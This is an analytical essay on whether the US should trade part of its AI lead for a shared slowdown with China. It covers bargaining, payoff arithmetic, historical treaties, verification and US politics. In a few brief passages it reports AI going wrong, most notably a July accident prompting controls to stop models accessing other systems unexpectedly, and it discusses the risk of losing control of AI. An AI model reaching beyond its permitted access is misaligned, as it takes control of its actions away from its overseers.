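Suppose Washington wanted inspectors in China's largest data centres and was willing to halve American research compute to get them. If it made the cut first and asked for inspections afterwards, China would already be gaining on American developers, and Beijing would have little reason to accept inspections in return for a cut it expected to continue anyway. Washington's threat to resume racing would also weaken, because a lasting cut would eventually use up about three months of a seven-month lead, leaving American developers to restart from a worse position.

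Washington would still have something to trade after a slowdown began. It could decide each month whether to continue, and China would have reason to care about that decision. The controls on chips, memory and equipment would also be as strong as before. But Washington could no longer ask for anything in return for the months it had already given up.

Supporters of going first can answer that a slowdown could be conditional. The United States could limit research compute for six months and let the limit lapse unless China took a matching step, such as opening some data centres to inspection. Giving up some of the lead is part of the purpose, because Beijing would learn little about American intentions from a gesture that sacrificed nothing.

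China's handling of the minerals ban shows that a country can make a conditional concession and keep its bargaining power. Beijing suspended the ban for a year and then for two months, and it can still let the suspension expire. The comparison is imperfect because China can stop shipments in a day, whereas American developers would need months to complete the training runs they had missed.

Beijing might also doubt that Washington would ever lift the limit. The November 2026 midterm elections showed that voters were unhappy with the AI industry, and OpenAI has paused training for safety reasons. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably guess that the Americans would stay slow even if China gave nothing in return. A conditional slowdown therefore needs a fixed end date and a step that China can take before then, and American companies have to be ready to resume.

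### Bargain now, or widen the lead first?

One argument for bargaining now is that American control of chips will lose value as China learns to make its own. The opposing view is that Washington should tighten the controls and negotiate later, when its advantage has grown. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months fits the second view.

China does not appear close to catching up in chip production, based on the latest figures. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even counting stockpiled and smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would become the main limit.

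*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume more than a year later. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, plans to increase advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs from which factories cut chips). But it still gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and extra processors are of limited use without memory.

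A president who opened negotiations in 2028 would therefore probably still face a China short of AI chips. This weakens the claim that Washington must bargain immediately or lose its leverage. But the forecast could be wrong. Huawei says its newest chips use its own memory designs but has not said who makes the memory. If there is a large hidden supply, the 1% estimate is too low.

Waiting also helps less than the production figures suggest. By the earlier arithmetic, doubling the compute ratio would add only about 3.25 months to the model lead, and drafting could reduce that gain. The controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

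The better reason to bargain early is that AI is developing quickly. The AI Futures Project expects software engineering to be fully automated between 2027 and 2030. If that is right, a government that waited until 2028 to improve its bargaining position might start negotiating after the most dangerous period had begun.

American policy could also reduce this leverage before Chinese chip production does. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Washington might let China buy Blackwell chips two or three years from now, by which time they would be behind the state of the art. If Washington sold them on the same terms as the H200, it would give up far more compute than in 2025, again without getting any limit on how China develops AI.

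## If both countries accepted the same limit, who would give up more?

The United States would give up more than China under a shared limit, because it would lose most or all of its lead in models while China caught up. Accepting a limit can make sense for the leading country only if its government sees a substantial risk of disaster in continuing to race. Terms that favoured the United States could make up for the loss. China might have reason to accept them, but they would be hard to agree on and maintain.

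### Why close rivals have more reason to stop

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the closer rivals are to each other, the more willing they should be to cancel a dangerous race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start may reasonably choose to run. But two runners who start together should call the race off if they can, because each would otherwise face about an even chance of death.

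Goldstein and Salib were writing in March 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many Americans that China had caught up and that the United States therefore had to race harder. They doubted that China had caught up, but thought that if it had, the United States should race less.

A bigger lead in AI may be worth more than a small one, unlike in a footrace, where the prize is the same for any margin of victory. Goldstein and Salib accept this, and give an example in which AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. In that case, each further step gains more than the last, so a country that is well ahead has good reason to continue. When two countries are nearly level, a step gains little and the rival can match it.

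This argument works well for countries at parity, but the United States is about seven months ahead. If AI research strongly speeds itself up, that lead could be like the nine-and-a-half-mile head start, and Washington should keep racing by Goldstein and Salib's reasoning. But very fast progress would also leave less time to keep AI under control, and their footrace analogy omits the possibility that both runners die.

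### How much risk a leader should accept

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth minus 100, and a disaster that hits both countries is worth minus 300. An agreement that preserves the present balance is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that racing ends in disaster, and *p* is a country's chance of winning if it doesn't, then:

value of racing = (1 − *d*) × (200*p* − 100) − 300*d*

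A leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 60 − 360*d* from racing, where *d* is the risk of disaster. This is more than 0 when *d* is below about 17%, so the leader should refuse the agreement unless it thinks the risk is higher than that. At even odds the first term is zero, so any risk of disaster makes the agreement better.

A common ceiling would not preserve the present balance, however, because it would let the follower catch up. If that makes the ceiling worth minus 20 to the leader, the risk has to be above about 22% before the leader should sign. The table gives the thresholds for other odds:

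| Chance of winning | Agreement worth 0 | Ceiling worth minus 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk | 7% |
| 65% | 9% | 15% |
| 80% | 17% | 22% |
| 90% | 21% | 26% |

All these values are invented, and the thresholds change a lot with them. If Washington thought losing control of AI was ten times as bad as losing to China, rather than three times, the 22% would fall to between 7% and 8%. If instead a 5% chance of disaster remained even under the ceiling, the 22% would rise to 26%. The minus 20 should be closer to zero if the American lead in compute matters more than the lead in models, and further below zero if China is much better at putting equally good models to use.

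The example still shows why people who agree about China can disagree about a ceiling, and why arguing about Chinese intentions will not settle their disagreement. An official who puts the risk of disaster at 2% should refuse the ceiling in every case where the United States is ahead, while someone who puts it at 50% should accept in every case.

### Why China might accept worse terms, and why such terms still fail

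China is in a much weaker position in the example. It has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth minus 60 to it even if there is no risk of disaster. If the risk is 5%, racing is worth minus 72 to China and 42 to the United States. Both would therefore do better under any agreement worth between 42 and 72 to the United States and the negative of that amount to China. Such an agreement might set a higher limit for American models, or let China reach the common limit only after a delay.

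A deal requires the two countries to hold similar beliefs about who would win. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks the odds are even, Beijing will give up at most 15 to avoid a 5% risk of disaster, and Washington will still want at least 42. They cannot both be right about the odds, but no deal is possible until one of them changes its mind or, at their current odds, both put the risk of disaster above about 9%.

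Beijing may well be confident that it can avoid defeat without an agreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a proposed agreement between the two countries, estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead but lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, drones and industrial robots. Its author doubts that a rising power would decide within a few years that it needed an extraordinarily invasive agreement to avoid defeat.

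Distrust makes this worse, because each government has a reason to exaggerate its confidence to get better terms. If Beijing said its developers would soon catch up without American chips, Washington could not easily tell whether Beijing believed it.

Even if the two countries held the same beliefs, they might be unable to rely on each other's promises. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that countries can fail to make a bargain they would both prefer to war if a future shift in power would tempt one of them to break it. He called this a commitment problem. A shared limit on AI creates this problem because it causes such a shift in power.

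Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% and China accepts terms under which it loses 50 and the United States gains 50. China does better than it would in a race, where its expected loss is 72. But if Chinese developers catch up while American developers wait, China would have even odds in a new race, and its expected loss would fall to 15. Beijing would then have good reason to demand equal terms or leave. If Washington expects this, it will not count on gaining the 50 and may prefer to race now for an expected gain of 42.

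The example leaves out what the United States would gain before China caught up, which might be worth having if catching up took several years. Also, if both countries thought the risk of disaster was above about 9%, even a China that had caught up would rather keep terms acceptable to Washington than start racing again.

American promises have the same weakness. Washington might offer to relax chip controls after several years of Chinese compliance, but a later president could refuse. The United States would also still have most of the world's advanced chips, so it could leave the agreement and start training again.

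### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed plan for a common ceiling is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes the main terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

- The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. They put the chips in data centres that inspectors from the other country can audit.
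- Both countries apply the same capability ceiling and raise it at the same rate and at the same time. Progress stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, while researchers use those models to work on safety.
- Existing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train models and sell them, and people in every country can use them.

AI companies also have to make their research public, so Chinese developers would no longer need to distil American models or guess how they work. Each country can destroy the other's compute if the agreement breaks down, which should stop either from using its accumulated chips to start a faster race. The scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia so that this can be done without attacking either homeland.

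Alexander acknowledges that the plan favours China in one respect. China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie" would improve its position. Chinese companies would come close to the frontier, and the United States would give up its secrets as well as its head start. The scenario presents part of this as a benefit, citing the risk that a few companies or one government could control the most powerful AI. A reader who worries about that risk will mind losing the lead less than the Pentagon would.

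Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is least likely to accept the terms likely to attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman thinks inspections cannot solve this because they show whether a country is obeying the terms but don't make the terms acceptable.

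Several other critics make a similar point. One of them, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. Zvi replies that if this is true, there is probably no deal both countries would accept, since even a very cooperative American government would want a lot in return for equality. But he adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments became desperate enough to sign them.

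The payoff example supports Zvi's reply up to a point. If the risk of disaster is low, Friedman's dilemma is real, because the smallest advantage Washington would accept is more than Beijing would concede or keep conceding. If both governments think the risk is high, a deal is possible despite the same dispute over relative power. But Friedman warns against assuming that more information will produce such agreement. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to better AI under foreign inspection.

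Replying to a related objection in the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But Washington would then have more reason to want a deal, because whichever country is falling behind has more to gain from one. A Chinese recovery therefore wouldn't end all hope of an agreement, though this doesn't show that both countries would want the same agreement at the same time. The best chance would probably come when they were nearly level and both frightened of what they were building.

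The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can learn new skills while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the president calls Xi and the two leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. A common ceiling needs many decisions like this, and each one could favour the country whose companies were further from the banned technique. The author replies that even such unstructured bargaining, combined with open research, would be better than the present situation.

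A right to destroy each other's compute would also affect the two countries unequally. If the United States had ten times as many chips as China, it would lose ten times as many in a mutual attack. The critique suggests that China might one day gain from triggering the destruction, because its economy may depend less on AI chips. It also points out that radar can detect a nuclear attack, while a panel of experts might argue for weeks about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous.

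Friedman reports that the team that wrote the scenario does not expect governments to adopt the plan, with individual estimates of its chances ranging from 3% to 15%. The team also puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Washington would therefore give up a lead for an agreement with roughly an even chance of lasting a decade intact.

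### How Beijing responded to the September proposal

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei called for both restrictions on China and cooperation with it. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry replied by warning against "fearmongering" and saying that all parties should work together on AI. In the reported reply, the ministry neither accepted nor rejected a limit on frontier models.

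Global Times published a longer response the day after the essay. The Chinese text, reproduced in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), calls the proposal a "Cold War script". It says Amodei wants to choke off China's supply of technology, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. It describes protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft as containment, along with the limits on chips and distillation.

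The commentary describes loss of control as one of several real problems that rapid AI progress has created for all of humanity, but it argues that Washington would use the problem to protect an American monopoly and keep China out of global governance. It also argues that slowing down without China would be pointless, because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI. American opponents of a unilateral slowdown make a similar argument.

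Global Times often uses harsher language than the Chinese government. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes the phrase to Beijing, but in the Chinese text the phrase is the newspaper's own. The best-known complaint from China's Commerce Ministry that month was a response to American accusations of industrial-scale distillation, not to Amodei's plan. The ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), dated three days before Amodei's essay.

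Official statements from before the proposal were more favorable to cooperation, but on equal terms. Xi's July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*). In May, he and Trump had agreed to hold government talks on AI. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays by Tsinghua University scholars, welcomed the talks, and its opening essay calls AI safety an area of cooperation that the two countries should not overlook.

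Some Chinese institutions take extreme risks seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder described the results as similar to his company's. Carnegie thinks this makes narrow talks on extreme risks possible, but it considers a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

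The Los Angeles Times quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society as saying that Beijing has an obvious question about what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute. Chinese officials may also fear what happens to the weaker side in such arrangements. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing. Told that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

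That is one remark from an unnamed person, but together with the Global Times commentary it suggests that if the chip controls stayed in place and Washington decided when to end them, Beijing could refuse a ceiling even though it would help China catch up.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States made an offer of this kind in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after these controls were working.

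The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before international inspection. At the end of the year, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Soviet leaders had reasons not to sign, even though the simple payoff example implies that the follower should have been eager to. They would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans kept their bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to make more bombs. A majority friendly to Washington would also have run the new authority. Stalin already had a bomb programme and good intelligence about the American one, so he had reason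 to think he could catch up without a deal.

The Global Times complaint about Amodei's proposal is also about the order of steps. China would face tighter restrictions at once, and negotiations over a shared slowdown would come later. Guerreschi, who leads a coalition campaigning for a US-China treaty, takes the Baruch Plan as an inspiration, but the plan's failure suggests that a country that is behind may refuse to accept restrictions first. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946, while China already has models only months behind the best.

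### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In February 1922 five countries agreed to openly unequal limits on their battleships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. The countries also scrapped many ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years.

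Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total and got 60%. Its government accepted because it could not afford to keep up with American shipyards, and an unlimited race would probably have left it with a worse ratio. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%, so Japan could not bluff its way to better terms.

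The treaty shows that a follower can accept an inferior position if it gets compensation and thinks the alternative is worse. Compliance was also easy to check, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But countries competed in building cruisers instead, since the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. As Japan grew stronger and more aggressive, its leaders came to see the ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

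An AI agreement like the naval treaty would set unequal limits on compute, which inspectors can count more easily than they can measure a model's ability. It might offer China better access to chips in return. It would still face the problem that ended the naval treaty, because terms that reflect the balance of power when they are signed may look unfair to a stronger China ten years later. But the naval limits held for about 14 years, longer than most supporters of an AI slowdown are asking for.

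### What cheating would do to a leader that had stopped

Verification would matter more to the United States under a common ceiling than it does today, because a lead protects the leader against secret projects. Suppose a hidden Chinese project makes one month's progress every ten months. If American models stayed seven months ahead of China's known models, the project would need almost six years to catch up. If a common ceiling had brought both countries level, the project would be ahead almost at once, and by about seven months after six years.

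In the payoff example, suppose the follower has a 20% chance of cheating undetected and winning. The ceiling's value to the leader then falls from minus 20 to minus 36, and the leader should refuse it unless it thinks the risk of disaster from racing is above 27%. A secret project could also cause the disaster itself, which would lower the ceiling's value further.

Plan A tries to make cheating too slow to be worthwhile. According to Astral Codex Ten, it says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and the power use of large data centres. It calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. If China had 4.6 million H100 equivalents, as IFP estimates, 1.5% would be about 69,000.

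The United States could cheat too, and if it hid the same percentage of its chips as China, it would hide about ten times as many. The same error rate is therefore a greater risk to China. But Friedman thinks China is much less suited than the United States to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. American employees can also talk to journalists and go to court more freely than Chinese ones, so a secret project would probably be harder to hide in the United States.

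The estimate of a decade depends on compute being the main obstacle for a hidden project. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most recent progress, a project with few chips could advance faster than estimated by using the research that Plan A requires companies to publish. The plan is also meant to slow algorithmic progress. But according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted that publication alone would not be enough and that most of this slowdown would have to come from regulation.

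Regulating algorithms is harder than counting chips. Another commenter imagines an overworked American agency taking months to notice and challenge a risky new technique that developers in several countries have copied by then. He doubts that such rules could slow progress by more than half, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend them to gain an advantage. If both countries accepted the same rule, the one that enforced it more strictly would give up more.

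Fear of AI might not prevent cheating either. A third commenter argues that governments that thought AI very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power by secretly going a little above it. Others reply that states sometimes keep their word, and that a frightened government might not want to run a secret project. One puts the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%.

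The verification technology is not ready. Alexander thinks the monitoring devices could be available in one or two years, but Friedman points to the scenario's own assessment that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Inspectors would also have to rely on each country's first declaration of its chips, and each government would worry that the other was using inspections to spy. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, as evidence that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive weapons. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

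Cheating would also get easier over time, because better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the equipment needed to train a given model. Alexander accepts that such agreements would become impossible once an ordinary university computer could train a dangerous model. The plan therefore aims to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two.

If inspectors caught China cheating, American developers would be as slow to restart as after a unilateral slowdown. Their advantage in chips would help them catch up if the hidden project was only slightly ahead and Washington acted quickly. A dispute over the evidence could add to the delay, because the government would have to decide whether to end the agreement without being certain that China had broken it.

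## Why has Washington refused so far?

President Trump has refused because he thinks the country that wins at AI will be the most powerful, and because he doesn't believe the dangers that supporters of a slowdown describe are real. Since September 2026 his administration has accepted outside audits of AI companies and a channel for reporting accidents to China, but it has not accepted any limit on how fast American companies develop stronger models.

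### From the May order to the September essay

In May Trump called off an AI executive order on the day he was due to sign it. The order would have set up a voluntary review in which developers submitted new models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*. Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China, and he thought it might have held back job creation. But a review before release was one of the measures least likely to reduce the American lead.

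Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a similar order that let companies decide whether the government would review their models, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office. The White House was tougher on Anthropic that June. It banned the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

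In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab signed, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

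Amodei's essay of September 12 went further and called for the slowdown itself. In the first step, Anthropic alone would give outside evaluators the same access to its systems as employees. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would only delay releases, so Musk's support for a slowdown was weaker than it first appeared.

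### Trump's answer and the September summit

When reporters asked Trump about the essay the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" talking about "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 14 he phoned Jensen Huang during a conference in Los Angeles and called the warnings "a hoax". He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

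Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November on the technology's risks and benefits. After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, possibly two, and said a leading country should not open its work to others. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

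Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted in July that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that Washington would not compromise on export controls (Asia Times, 2026). The results were close to this prediction. An incident channel could still help in an emergency, but in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

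### Has the position moved since?

The administration has acted on oversight. At the end of September Trump and the leading AI companies signed a pledge that he called morally binding. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams running the controls, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech site iDNES.cz. In October Trump announced a federal superintelligence unit under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead.

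On December 3 officials met the companies again, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which also promises a timetable for technical controls that would stop models from accessing other systems unexpectedly. These promises respond to the kind of accident that happened in July, but they don't limit how fast a company can train stronger models.

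Talks with China have followed the same pattern. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead US negotiator, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit the development of stronger models. The same day, Trump told the summit of Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as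 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Meanwhile, the companies have gone further than the government asks. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects would continue and that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI should become.

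### The belief that losing to China is the greatest danger

Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the "biggest risk" of AI was that China would get ahead. He also said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead". If he is right, a slowdown would undermine the talks that might produce a shared limit. But China agreed to those talks when its models were less than a year behind, so its willingness does not seem to depend on a very large gap. Its agreement also does not show that Beijing would leave the talks if the gap shrank by a month or two.

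Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that even a six-day lead matters. He says a country that gets a new hacking model six days before its rival can find and repair its own weaknesses, while the country that is behind may be attacked through its own. This is a good reason to want to be first, but a weaker reason to refuse any slowdown unless the two countries are nearly level. A seven-month lead that shrank by six days would still be almost seven months.

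Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, calls the contest "a moral race" as well as an economic and military one. That view makes compromise harder, because an official who sees a contest between good and evil is less likely to consider trading away part of the lead than one who sees the lead as a strategic asset.

Many officials also see little danger in going ahead without a slowdown. Trump says that robots "are not going to be taking over the world". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that human-level AI is imminent "a distraction". Anyone who thinks the risk is very low will almost automatically refuse a slowdown, as in the payoff example earlier. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, does not go so far. He wants "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but says that losing the edge to China would itself threaten national security.

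### Hostility to China in both parties

Fear of China shaped AI policy under Biden too. According to Transformer, reporters who spoke to Biden's senior officials found that every background conversation came back to China. Biden's officials responded by restricting China's access to chips, while Trump's also cite the rivalry as a reason to remove rules at home. A proposal to slow American companies therefore meets resistance from people who disagree about much else in AI policy.

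Politicians who favour cooperation with China can be attacked for it. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. By contrast, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that people can get almost anything done by attaching the word China to it.

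Hostility toward China explains Congress's caution better than it explains Trump's refusal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he held hands with Xi and praised their "very special relationship". He also approved the sale of H200 chips to China, which many China hawks opposed. The Random Lengths News opinion article *Whoever Wins AI* (2026) argues that he uses hawkishness as a tool and drops it when it threatens the AI economy. His motives are open to interpretation, but his record suggests that he objects more to limiting American companies than to dealing with China.

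### The economic weight of AI

Trump's remarks when he postponed the May order suggest that the economy matters to him. He said AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker". Random Lengths News also reports that AI accounts for roughly half of the 2026 growth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, but this is weaker evidence because the article attributes the figure only to "some estimates".

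A rule that slowed only frontier AI would not directly restrict most of this activity, but investors are also paying for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such offering in history. OpenAI may spend $115 billion more than it earns through 2029. If investors decided that better models would arrive years later, they might provide less money for chips and data centres, and industries the rule did not cover would slow down too.

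Nobody knows how large this effect would be, since the pauses so far have been short and voluntary. Some businesses might even gain, because older chips and models would stay competitive for longer.

### How the industry spread the race argument

Technology companies cited the race with China to resist regulation long before the present dispute. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that if it restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". An article in the publication Transformer, based on a research paper, describes both examples and several more.

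Other companies used the argument to ask for money or contracts. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every policy it wanted. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China.

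The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, considers the story of an AI race with China a critical asset for American companies because it links economic goals to security goals and brings the companies government support. Several of Trump's advisers came from businesses that promoted this story. Michael Kratsios, for example, was a managing director at Scale AI, whose chief executive told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement after the inauguration that America "must win the AI war".

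This evidence shows that companies profited from the argument and repeated it, but officials might have believed it anyway. They can read Chinese plans for themselves, and American worries grew in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. People worried about AI safety also helped spread the fear of losing. Amodei proposed in 2024 that democracies should scale up quickly while denying chips to their rivals. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, also financed some of the think tanks behind Biden's chip policy.

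By September 2026, the AI companies had partly lost control of an argument their industry had made for years. Altman and Amodei were asking for restraint, and the president used that argument to answer them.

### Suspicion of the companies that ask for rules

David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning trying to use rules to protect a company from competitors. He wrote that Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission if its unreleased models were so frightening. He added that the company also had a selfish reason for caution, because it might be liable if its products enabled a serious cyberattack.

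Trump is suspicious for the opposite reason. Sacks thinks the rules would help Anthropic, but Trump thinks they would ruin it and treats the request as too strange to be honest. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes Sacks's case in more detail. It argues that complicated rules act as "barriers to entry" because Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety staff but a ten-person start-up cannot. It also argues that restrictions on open models would push customers towards paying companies like Anthropic. The second point is a stronger objection to a frontier-only slowdown than the first. No ten-person start-up trains frontier models, and a law could exempt small companies by applying only above a compute threshold. But measures against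 open models and distillation would help Anthropic's business whether or not they made anyone safer.

Critics who want more regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf worries that the industry would end up policing itself, which is what the pledge Trump signed in September relies on.

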